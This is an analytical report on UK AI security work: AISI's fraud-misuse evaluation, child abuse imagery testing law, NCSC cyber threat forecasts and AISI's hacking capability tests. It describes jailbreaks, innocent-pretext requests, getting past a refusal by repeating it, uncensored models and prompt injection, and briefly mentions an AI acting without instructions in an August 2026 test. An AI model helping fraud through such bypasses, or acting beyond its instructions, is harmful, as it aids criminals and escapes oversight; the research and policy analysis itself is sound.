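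The government promised an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost two years of the earlier budget. The money was part of the package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). None of these figures shows how much AISI spends on each subject.

### How far Kyle was right

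Kyle's claim is fairly accurate as a description of priorities. AISI was working on cyber attacks, dangerous science, safeguards and loss of control before February 2025, and was still working on all of them in October 2026. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because a much larger staff took on a lot of new work. Research on crime and on society's resilience grew from very little. Work on loss of control probably grew more than either, since it includes the Alignment Project and three of the agenda's eleven strands, although Meyer had thought AISI was turning away from it. Cyber research became far more visible, but only in 2026.

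AISI mainly relabelled its persuasion research and much of its work on society. Its scope narrowed most clearly on bias, but even there it gave up a stated intention more than an active programme. That still matters, because nothing AISI has published suggests that it uses its early access to models to check them for discrimination.

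## Research on fraud, cybercrime and child abuse images

In February 2025, ministers announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office to study how criminals might use AI. Five months later, AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the work. By late October 2026, AISI's blog listed three posts mainly about crime: a research plan, a statement on AI-generated child abuse images and a study of fraud. AISI had also joined an international exercise that tested AI agents on dangers including fraud, and had partnered with the voice-AI company ElevenLabs to study the security of voice systems.

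### The plan of July 2025

*How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the plan AISI published on 3 July 2025, begins with the abilities that worried the team most. Models could produce realistic audio, images and video with little effort, making impersonation easier, perhaps even in a live conversation with the victim. They were also getting better at planning, and with web search they could help a criminal design and adapt an attack. AI agents might eventually commit crimes on a large scale without human supervision. AISI expected more misuse as small models spread to phones and other consumer devices, where developers cannot see how people use a model that runs entirely on the device.

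The work had three parts. In risk modelling, the team divides a crime into stages and asks where AI would help the criminal most. Technical research then measures how much models actually help. The team planned to test models with images and sound as well as text, test consumer apps built on AI models, and search anonymised usage data for signs of misuse. It also used red teaming, in which crime specialists play the offender. The third part, interventions, was the vaguest. AISI said it was gathering evidence for later decisions and proposed no particular measure.

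The one detailed study on the blog covers only text, although realistic audio and video came first in AISI's list of concerns.

### How the fraud study worked

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses three scenarios to test how much useful advice language models give to someone planning a fraud. In a romance scam, the criminal uses a false identity to build an online relationship with someone and then asks for money. In CEO impersonation, the criminal poses as a senior executive to make an employee transfer money or reveal confidential information. In identity theft, the criminal obtains and uses someone's personal data, for example to take over an account. The researchers wrote nine versions in total, adapting each scenario for a person with few technical skills, a person with technical knowledge and an organised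 group.

Many earlier tests asked a model a single question and recorded whether it refused. Criminals can spread a plan over a long conversation, so Mai and colleagues divided each fraud into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. They wrote an opening request and a follow-up for each stage and gave the model all twelve in order. Law enforcement and policy experts checked that the requests were realistic.

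Every set of requests came in two forms, one that stated the criminal purpose openly and one that asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. The researchers also compared two simple jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards, with no jailbreak. They ran 20,088 evaluations in total.

The fourteen models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and Grok 4. Two were "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, retrained to remove the safeguards.

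Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measures how close an answer is to material that a criminal could use immediately. "Information access" measures how far it goes beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. A refusal scores 1 on both scales, and generic information scores 2. An answer scores 4 on actionability if it contains ready-to-use material, and 4 on information access if it gives detailed guidance that includes troubleshooting.

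The researchers compared GPT-4.1's grades with those of human experts, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. On actionability, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.72, against 0.85 among the experts themselves. On information access it was 0.79, about as good as the experts' 0.76. (The paper's discussion of its limitations has this the wrong way round, describing agreement as weaker on information access.)

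### What the models gave away

Most answers were of little use to a criminal, as these results from Mai and colleagues show.

| Share of answers | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| All models, scoring 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models, scoring 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Uncensored models, scoring 4 or more | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The choice of model affected actionability more than anything else the researchers varied. With an innocent pretext, the average score ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for the uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful. AISI concluded in its summary of the study, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, that safety training rather than capability determines the risk.

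AISI's summary attributed the most harmful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards, but the findings were less clear-cut. Only two of the fourteen models were uncensored. Even if those two had supplied a seventh of all answers, they would account for a little over half of the high scores on actionability and only about a fifth of those on information access. Mistral Medium, which was not uncensored, had the highest average for information access. AISI also reported no trend with extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. However, Mai and colleagues found that longer reasoning was associated with more help for the criminal among the six models with this ability.

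The innocent pretext raised scores by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The difference was largest for identity theft, where the requests were more technical. Models refused almost all of these when the purpose was openly criminal (an average of 1.17 for actionability) but gave more help when the user claimed to be doing legitimate work (1.89). In the other two scenarios, the models were slightly more likely to answer openly criminal requests, probably because many innocent people also want help writing a persuasive message.

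The simple jailbreaks made almost no difference. The researchers did not try more advanced ones, which they thought would probably work better.

Some individual answers show that the safeguards and the grading were inconsistent. One model refused a request because the conversation as a whole pointed to a crime, but it supplied technical details when the researchers ran the same request again, so an offender could get around a refusal by repeating the request. An uncensored model, asked for realistic backstories for dating profiles, told the user to be honest and not to invent a persona, but the grader still gave the answer a 4 for actionability.

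### What the study says about real offenders

The study involved no offenders or other users, so it provides little direct evidence about them. The requests were also fixed in advance, whereas a real criminal would react to the model's answers and rephrase any requests it refused.

The low scores for information access depend on experts' judgement of what a web search would find. Mai and colleagues did not compare people using a model with people using only a search engine, which AISI had done in its virology test, but they called for future work to do so. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the evaluation also needs repeating on newer ones.

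The study treats the model as an adviser to a criminal, but a criminal could also have the model talk to the victim. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examined this in romance-baiting, in which fraudsters build a victim's trust over a long period. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims, and compared how well an AI agent and a human operator won people's trust over seven days. They concluded that current models can pass as human in such conversations. Existing safeguards miss the fraud because warm, supportive conversation is harmless in itself. This is compatible with AISI's results, because a syndicate that already knows how to run a romance scam has little use for advice but would save a lot of money if it could replace the staff who write to victims.

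### Images of child abuse

The law was the first obstacle to testing whether AI models could produce child sexual abuse images. Making or possessing such material is a crime in the UK, even if no real child appears in it, and there was no exception for safety research. A developer whose test produced such an image would therefore have committed an offence. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published in December 2025, says most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

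On the same day, AISI and the child-safety organisation Thorn (2025) published a voluntary protocol for developers and for the websites that host AI models. It covers every stage from training a model to moderating what users make with it. It also lists unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting abuse images in training data.

AISI acknowledged that checks before release alone cannot prevent misuse, because offenders will keep adapting models after release, especially open-weight models on their own computers. It promised to map how offenders make and exchange child abuse images, and to look for where technical or legal measures would work best.

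### The new offence and the testing defence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted for creating child abuse images, including programs, data and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Until now the law has banned the images but not the specialised models that produce them. According to the UK government's factsheet on the Act (2026), offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to others.

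The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The wording supports this, since a general-purpose image model that somebody misuses was not made for that misuse. The defences cover people who had no reason to suspect what they had, people investigating crime, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

None of these clearly covers a company or charity that wants to test a model, so ministers added a separate power to the bill in November 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government's argument in the Lords that testers could otherwise face prosecution for any illegal images they created. The Secretary of State will authorise the testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that they could include technology firms and child-safety charities.

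Under the final version, tests could cover extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and advice on grooming children, as well as abuse images, according to a letter about the amendments from Hanson (2025), the minister responsible for the bill in the Lords. AISI and the Home Office are to consult experts on the conditions, which should stop material from leaking and protect the wellbeing of the researchers who have to look at it.

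Neither measure was in effect by late August 2026. The Act became law on 29 April, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the new offence was not among them. Under the Act's commencement section, ministers will choose when the offence starts, except that the Scottish government will set the date for Scotland and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice will set the date there. The testing defence needs regulations that Parliament must approve in draft, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. The government does not appear to have made any yet, so developers still have to rely on the indirect methods.

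### Counting crime done with AI

AISI's results cannot be compared with the amount of fraud that criminals actually commit with AI, because the available figures do not separate it from other fraud. Mai and colleagues cite annual losses of £106 million from romance fraud and average losses of more than £10,000 from CEO fraud, and say identity fraud makes up 59% of reported fraud cases. These figures come from the City of London Police, Lloyds Bank and the fraud-prevention body Cifas, so only some of them are official.

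AISI says AI-enabled fraud is hard to measure because fraudsters hide what they do, and reports of it do not always record which model was used or how well its safeguards worked. Victims who receive a convincing email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it. AISI says incidents are rising, which may well be right, but its tests cannot confirm this or estimate the cost.

The data on abuse images is better because analysts can examine the images themselves. The main source is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* reports that the combined total of images and videos rose only 14%, to 8,029. These figures imply that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. In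 the first half of 2026, the IWF found more AI-generated images than in all of 2025.

Offenders probably did not make a third fewer images in 2025. The IWF warns that its count of videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and the same presumably applies to images. As images become more realistic, analysts may also find it harder to tell which ones are AI-generated. The rise in videos is too large to dismiss, especially as capable open-source video models became much more widely available that year. But the IWF's figures cover only the material it found, not all that exists.

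### Whether testing models is a good way to fight crime

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that capability tests are a poor guide to harm. A model may have an ability that criminals have no use for, or may make a crime much cheaper without doing anything new. They want assessments to include how attackers operate and how much damage results. The objection seems even stronger for fraud than for hacking, because hundreds of thousands of people already know how to deceive someone for money. Measuring how much expert knowledge a model provides makes sense for biological weapons, since the need for that knowledge is a real barrier to making them.

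 That number is a guess, but fraud is so common that a lack of know-how cannot be what holds it back.

Mai and colleagues accept part of this. They cite the same paper, and police helped them build their scenarios around real methods of fraud. Their main answer is that a repeatable test will show whether the danger grows as models improve. That is a reasonable use for the test, provided nobody takes a low score to mean that AI-enabled fraud is rare. The study also gave AISI a practical measure to recommend, closer monitoring of open-weight models. Offenders can still choose models without safeguards, but testing can show how much those models help them.

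The case for testing is stronger for abuse images than for fraud. Abuse images are illegal in every context, so a developer who finds that a model can produce them knows to block them. Most of the text a fraudster needs, however, is legal and often useful to other people, so blocking it all would make the model worse for everyone.

Other remedies may matter more for ordinary crime. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes research involving the Alan Turing Institute and based on interviews with government, industry and police. The research recommended "combatting AI with AI". Better tools for detectives would help against offenders using any AI model. But evidence for most of the alternatives is also thin. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding only limited evidence that most measures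 for managing AI risks work in practice.

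## The cyber centre's assessments of 2024 and 2025

AISI measures what AI models can do, while the NCSC tries to judge how attackers will use them. The NCSC published one forecast on 24 January 2024, more than a year before AISI changed its name, and another on 7 May 2025, less than three months after. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the next two years and was mostly about reconnaissance and phishing (sending fraudulent messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software). In the second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the centre was more worried about attackers using AI to find and exploit software flaws.

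### How the NCSC reaches its judgements

The NCSC does not say whether a particular judgement rests on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work or public sources. Neither assessment describes a real attack or cites a test of an AI model.

Pat McFadden, the minister who then ran the Cabinet Office, launched the 2025 assessment in Manchester at CYBERUK, the centre's own conference. In his speech, *Cyber is a poster child for growth* (McFadden, 2025), he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", but did not say whether officials had removed anything from the classified version. The retailers M&S, the Co-op and Harrods had suffered serious cyber incidents in the preceding weeks. McFadden called these a wake-up call but did not attribute them to AI.

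The NCSC's analysts belong to a wider profession under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office that develops common standards for the UK's intelligence bodies. In the March 2025 version of those standards, PHIA (2025) asks analysts to keep a fully referenced copy of each assessment for audit, including any evidence that contradicts a judgement. Officials with the right clearance can presumably use these copies to check the NCSC's reasoning, but everyone else has to trust it or wait to see whether the forecasts come true.

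### The probability yardstick

Forecasts can be checked against later events only if their meaning is definite, so both assessments use the "probability yardstick", a scale that ties certain phrases to ranges of probability. Defence Intelligence (2023), which serves the Ministry of Defence, says it developed the original in the early 2000s and that the whole UK intelligence assessment community now uses an updated form. The percentages below come from the official version in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the examples come from the NCSC's 2025 assessment.

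| Term | Probability | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% | None |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% | Attackers develop fully automated, advanced attacks |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag |
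| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% | A technical surprise |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% | AI improves skilled attackers' discovery of zero-days |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Intrusions become more frequent and intense |

The scale deliberately leaves gaps between its ranges because, according to Defence Intelligence, a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. Similarly, PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. The scale also has no term for an even chance, so an analyst who thinks an event is as likely as not has to choose a term for a higher or lower probability.

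The word "unlikely" is the easiest to misread. The NCSC judged fully automated attacks unlikely in the period to 2027, which on the yardstick means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three, although in ordinary English it sounds reassuring. A hospital that did nothing about a one-in-four risk because an official had called it unlikely would be planning badly. If the NCSC called twelve unrelated events unlikely, about three or four of them should happen, and if none did, the analysts would probably have been overestimating the danger. A single "unlikely" event that does happen is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but it does not prove that the analysts made a mistake.

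The NCSC uses "realistic possibility" for events that it thinks will probably not happen, although the phrase sounds like a warning that something is coming.

The yardstick also doesn't cover the quality of the evidence. Two analysts could both say "unlikely", even if one had read years of intercepted messages and the other was doing little more than guessing. PHIA rates confidence separately as high, moderate or low, based on the sources, the quality of the analysis and how fast the subject is changing. Neither NCSC assessment gives a confidence rating. One would have been useful, because AI changes quickly and PHIA treats volatility as one of the main reasons for lower confidence.

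### Which attackers would gain in 2024 and 2025

The main finding of the January 2024 assessment was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, but unevenly. To show the differences, the NCSC rated the "uplift", or extra ability, that AI would give three groups of attackers at five stages of an attack.

The strongest group was highly capable states, with expertise in both AI and hacking and plenty of money. Next came other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised criminals, all of them skilled but with fewer resources. The weakest group, the novices, included opportunistic criminals, less skilled hackers for hire, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. The ratings rose from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" to plain "uplift" and then "significant uplift". (It is easy to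 assume that "moderate uplift" is more than "uplift", but it is less.)

In reconnaissance, the two stronger groups would get moderate uplift and novices uplift. The largest gains would be in social engineering, which in this rating included phishing and password theft, with uplift for the two stronger groups and significant uplift for novices. AI could already hold a convincing conversation with a victim and write a lure without the spelling and translation mistakes that often give phishing away. The NCSC expected that by 2025 everyone would find it difficult to tell whether a password reset request was genuine, however much they knew about security.

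The NCSC's ratings for tools (malicious software and exploits) were more mixed. It saw a "realistic possibility" of uplift for highly capable states, and expected minimal uplift for the middle group and moderate uplift for novices. For lateral movement through a network, it expected minimal uplift for the two stronger groups and none for novices. It expected AI to make existing techniques more efficient, which probably helps little if an attacker has not mastered them. It expected all three groups to get uplift in exfiltration, because AI can summarise stolen files quickly and pick out the valuable ones.

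Despite their large gains, novices are not the most dangerous group. The NCSC noted that their gains in social engineering and tools started "from a low base", so a novice could improve a great deal and still be far behind a state team. The centre worried instead that many more people would be able to break into accounts and devices.

The ratings do not fully match the accompanying text. The NCSC wrote that most of the middle group would gain moderate uplift in social engineering and exfiltration, although it had rated both a level higher. It also judged it "highly likely" that any limited help with exploits would go only to attackers who were already capable, but gave novices a higher rating for tools than the middle group. Perhaps the NCSC meant that novices would benefit from tools others had made, since it expected the middle group to pass AI tools on to them. Either way, the ratings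 are too rough for small differences between them to mean much.

The low ratings for tools rested on the NCSC's assumptions that AI could write malicious software that evades security filters only if its developers had good examples to train it on, and that most of these examples would be out of reach for attackers other than highly capable states. The centre saw a realistic possibility that those states had large enough collections, which explains their unusual rating. It expected other attackers to steal more examples over time.

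The other assumption was that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" before 2026. The NCSC defined "transformative AI" as an advanced system that changes society, such as AGI. It said a breakthrough could have significant implications for malicious software and zero-day exploits, and recommended keeping the assumption under review. A breakthrough would make the most difference at the stages where the NCSC expected little help from AI, so its most reassuring ratings were also its least reliable. Four months later, AISI's first published hacking tests found that AI had roughly a beginner's skills at single steps, which fits the NCSC's caution at the time.

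The assessment also treated growth in the number, complexity and impact of cyber operations as a sign that attackers had succeeded in using AI. This is a poor test because attacks can increase for many other reasons. McFadden reported in 2025 that the NCSC had counted 12 incidents of the highest severity in the previous year, three times as many as the year before. This rise would count as a sign of AI use under the NCSC's test, but the figure does not show that AI was responsible.

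### The ransomware judgement

The NCSC concluded that AI would "likely" contribute to the global ransomware threat over the next two years, meaning a probability of 55% to 75%. It based this judgement on its view of phishing, which criminals often use to get into a network before encrypting its files. If AI improves phishing, more criminals will get in. The NCSC was much more confident, nearly certain, that attacks in general would increase.

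The NCSC left this difference out of its press release, which was headlined "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI" and said without qualification that better access and targeting "will contribute" to the threat. The National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's fight against organised crime, kept closer to the original. James Babbage, its director general for threats, said the threat was "likely" to increase, and named fraud and child sexual abuse as other crimes that AI would particularly affect. AISI's criminal misuse team took up both subjects a year later.

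The press release also gave a reason to doubt that AI would matter much to ransomware. The NCSC said that most incidents come from poor basic security rather than sophisticated techniques. Criminals who can already get in with an old password have less need for AI to improve their phishing emails.

Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the effect of AI "evolutionary not revolutionary". By December 2026 the centre was using much stronger language, as in its publication *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

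### The 2025 judgements on software flaws

In May 2025 the NCSC led with a judgement much like the one from 2024. It said AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, which would make intrusions more frequent and intense. It still expected attackers to improve existing methods, and thought it highly likely that these improvements would increase harm more than any new kind of attack would between then and 2027.

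But the centre now judged it "highly likely" that the most important development would be the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. It assessed known flaws and zero-days separately.

The cyber centre judged that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities in systems whose owners had not installed the fix, and shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation, which was already down to days. AI can therefore make an organisation less secure even if the organisation changes nothing. The imaginary maker of pump controllers, for example, left a flaw unfixed for two weeks. If attackers usually needed a month to write an exploit, the company would normally be safe by the time they had one, but if they need only three days, it is exposed for eleven.

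The NCSC thought it highly likely that faster exploitation would increase the threat to critical national infrastructure or its suppliers. It was particularly concerned about poorly protected operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. Operators often cannot switch off such equipment whenever a fix arrives, so a shorter deadline is harder for them to meet than for an ordinary office.

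The NCSC's judgement on zero-days was narrower, covering skilled attackers who could build their own AI systems or fine-tune existing models (train them further for a particular job). It said AI would "highly likely" help these attackers discover and exploit unknown flaws. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change" in defences.

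The 40% to 50% probability applies only if defences fail to improve fast enough, and the NCSC did not say how probable that was. Suppose, as an illustration, that there were a 60% chance of defences lagging, and that critical systems would become more vulnerable only in that case. The overall chance would then be 24% to 30%, which on the yardstick is closer to "unlikely" than to "realistic possibility". The condition also makes the forecast hard to check. If critical systems are no more vulnerable in 2027, the forecast could still have been right, because their owners may have improved the defences, perhaps in response to the NCSC's warning.

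### The digital divide

AI can also help defenders find flaws they want to fix. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that using AI in defence would offset AI's impact on the threat, but that it did not yet know by how much. A year later it saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It said there would therefore almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that were more vulnerable.

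If universal access is very improbable, some systems will almost certainly go without it, but it does not follow that a large proportion will. The NCSC may have had unpublished evidence on this point. As ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* noted, the NCSC also did not say who would go without. Small firms with no security staff are an obvious guess, but a large hospital with old equipment might be worse off than a new company that rents all its software from a big provider.

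The NCSC put the divide in the headline of its press release for the launch, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*. In the release, the centre described a divide between organisations, whereas the assessment had described one between systems. The assessment's wording is more useful, because one organisation can have both a well-defended email service and a server that nobody has updated for years.

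Of the 2025 judgements, this one has perhaps the clearest consequence for policy. Because many systems are exposed, help has to reach everyone, which is what the NCSC meant when it wrote that "cyber security at scale" would become increasingly important. The government could concentrate on protecting a few important targets if the main danger were a few highly skilled attackers with zero-days.

### The spread of tools

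The NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools for breaking into systems would spread to more states and more non-state groups. It expected this to happen mainly through sales. Companies that sell intrusion products would almost certainly add AI to them. Skilled criminals would highly likely concentrate on getting around the safeguards of available AI models, and would also adapt commercial tools for penetration testing, in which companies hire specialists to attack their systems and report weaknesses. The criminals would then rent out the resulting tools "as a service" to customers who would not need to understand how they work.

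A safeguard that stops nearly every novice may therefore achieve little if one expert finds a way around it and sells access. The NCSC still thought novices would become more capable, though from a low base, and would use AI for opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

The NCSC thought most attackers would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models rather than build their own. It also judged, without its usual probability term, that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It added that the release of capable open-source models "likely" made it easier for both defenders and attackers to build similar models and specialised tools.

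### AI systems as targets

The NCSC's 2024 assessment explicitly excluded threats to AI tools and the risks of adding such tools to a company's systems, but two of the six key judgements in its 2025 assessment covered these subjects.

The NCSC assessed that the growing use of AI across the UK, particularly in critical national infrastructure, "almost certainly" gives adversaries more to attack. The danger extends beyond the model because companies connect AI to their data, internal systems and operational technology. Attackers could type malicious instructions into the AI system themselves, which is direct prompt injection, or hide them in text the system processes, which the NCSC calls indirect prompt injection. They could also exploit ordinary software flaws or tamper with a supplier's product. The NCSC judged that attackers would almost certainly take advantage of these openings.

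The other judgement was that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give state-linked attackers and criminals more opportunity to misuse AI. This is close to a truism, which PHIA asks analysts to avoid. PHIA also asks for judgements that evidence could in principle contradict, and it is hard to imagine what would contradict this one. The NCSC's supporting details are more useful, warning about weak encryption, careless storage of login details, and the collection of so much user data that an attacker could identify individuals and target them.

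It also wrote that "there is a risk" that AI developers, rushing to market, would put an early release ahead of security. The press release said they would "almost certainly" do so. The original phrase is not on the yardstick, and a reader could take it to mean anything from 5% to 95%. The press release gave a probability, but nothing in the published assessment supports such a high one.

### Fully automated attacks

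Two of the most informative forecasts in the 2025 assessment, on fully automated attacks (which it judges unlikely) and on zero-days, appear in the body and not among the key judgements. The key judgements are mostly near-certainties about trends that had already begun, and five of the six include "almost certainly".

The NCSC said that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027". An attack would contradict this only if it were advanced and ran from start to finish without human involvement. A simple attack that an AI agent carried out alone would not qualify. The NCSC did not define "advanced", so people could dispute whether any real attack counts.

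The deadline is also vague. "To 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and the NCSC's press release said "the next two years", which suggests May 2027. None of these dates had passed by early December 2026.

The NCSC judged that skilled people would have to stay involved, but would almost certainly keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and rapidly changing malicious software to avoid detection. It considered skilled attackers highly likely to use such automation by 2027 to evade defenders and attack more targets. Defenders without effective AI of their own would be highly likely to find this mixture of human and machine work harder to detect and stop. The forecast would still be correct if one person supervised many attacks at once and approved only an occasional decision, so the difference from full automation may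 matter less to a victim than it sounds.

### From phishing to vulnerabilities

Under PHIA's standards, analysts should explain how their key judgements differ from earlier ones. The NCSC wrote only that the 2025 assessment "builds on" the one from 2024, so readers have to compare the two themselves.

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers "primarily" with social engineering. Its 2025 assessment listed social engineering among attackers' existing uses of AI and did not contain the word "phishing". The 2025 assessment put more emphasis on AI's role in vulnerability research. The NCSC had said in 2024 that this research would continue to rely on human expertise in the near term, but in 2025 it said attackers were almost certainly already using AI for it. The two statements are compatible, since an expert can use AI and still be indispensable.

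The NCSC was probably still worried about phishing, but AI could already write convincing emails before the first assessment, so there was little left to forecast. AI's ability to help find security flaws was newer and still improving. It is also more serious in one respect, because training staff to recognise suspicious messages does not protect a vulnerable server.

The text also no longer mentioned ransomware, although it still mentioned criminals. This omission is harder to explain, particularly because McFadden was talking about the extortion of British retailers that same month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported the NCSC's later judgement that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure was "highly likely" to involve AI-powered malicious software by 2028.

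The centre also replaced its assumption that there would be no breakthrough with a warning: "Technical surprise is likely." On the yardstick, "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance, in this case of something the analysts had not foreseen. This was more honest than assuming there would be no surprise, but it fits awkwardly with so many judgements of 95% or more. Those judgements could still hold after a surprise, because most are only predictions that a trend will continue, and faster progress in AI would make them more accurate. A surprise could most easily overturn the judgement on full automation. By early November 2026 the NCSC had published a further assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028.

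The government had been publishing warnings about AI and cyber attacks for more than a year when Kyle spoke in Munich, so the renaming of AISI did not create the interest in cyber threats. There is also no sign that the renaming caused the change of emphasis in the 2025 assessment, since the progress of the technology is enough to explain it.

### What the NCSC left out

The 2025 assessment covers intrusion into computer systems and expressly excludes influence operations, in which a state or group tries to manipulate public opinion. This scope makes sense for an organisation that defends networks, but a hostile state could combine the two. It could steal a politician's emails, add forgeries made with AI, and publish them all. The NCSC's forecast would cover the theft but not the forgery, which might do more damage. AISI covers some aspects of influence operations through its research on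 persuasion.

Neither assessment considers an AI system that attacks someone without an attacker's instructions. The NCSC treated AI as a tool that people use or as a target, and by automation it meant automation by criminals and states. Kyle had raised the danger of AI acting without such instructions in Munich three months before the second assessment, but it fell under AISI's work on loss of control. The August 2026 incident in AISI's cyber tests was an event of this kind, and the NCSC had published no probability for it.

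## Testing AI models for hacking ability

How much AI helps attackers depends partly on how well models can hack, which AISI measures directly. In May 2024 the best models it tested could manage beginners' exercises, one step at a time. By late 2026 two OpenAI models could take control of a simulated company network with serious security, without human help and typically for a few hundred dollars. During that time AISI had to replace its tests several times because they became too easy.

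### Tasks, budgets and repeated attempts

AISI still uses capture-the-flag tasks to test individual skills. The model works as an agent with software tools and no human help, and it passes a task if it retrieves a hidden string of text. The skills tested include cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacking websites.

AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 of the 96 tasks then in the suite for historical comparisons. The table shows those 70.

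| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. Two years later, the best models averaged 50%, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, had a 73% success rate on expert tasks.

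A score like this depends on how long the researchers let the model work. Models read and write text in tokens, which are roughly the size of a short word, and trying more ideas uses more of them. AISI sets a token budget for each attempt. It has used 2.5 million tokens for the easier tasks, up to 50 million for the harder ones and up to 100 million for a whole simulated network. A low budget lets AISI compare old and new models on equal terms, but a well-funded attacker would not stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI found that raising the budget changes both the scores and how fast the most capable models appear to improve, because recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

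A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. After AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold, the same model scored nearly ten percentage points higher. In another comparison, AISI's best scaffold reached the same success rate with about 13% of the tokens. A published score therefore reflects the combination of model, scaffold and token budget, and a determined user could often get better results from the model.

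A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI usually runs each task five or ten times and reports the average. This is stricter than its method in May 2024, which counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. Under that method, a model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 66% of the time.

### Cyber time horizons

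A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. AISI's alternative, the cyber time horizon, measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the method.

AISI first assigns each task the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. The figure refers to the human's time, so the model may be faster or slower. It also applies only to tasks like AISI's, since models fail at some things that people do quickly.

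Finally, AISI takes the best model at each date and fits an exponential curve to the results. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, which gives 1.5 doublings a year, or about 2.8-fold growth. In February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which gives 2.55 doublings a year, or about 5.9-fold growth.

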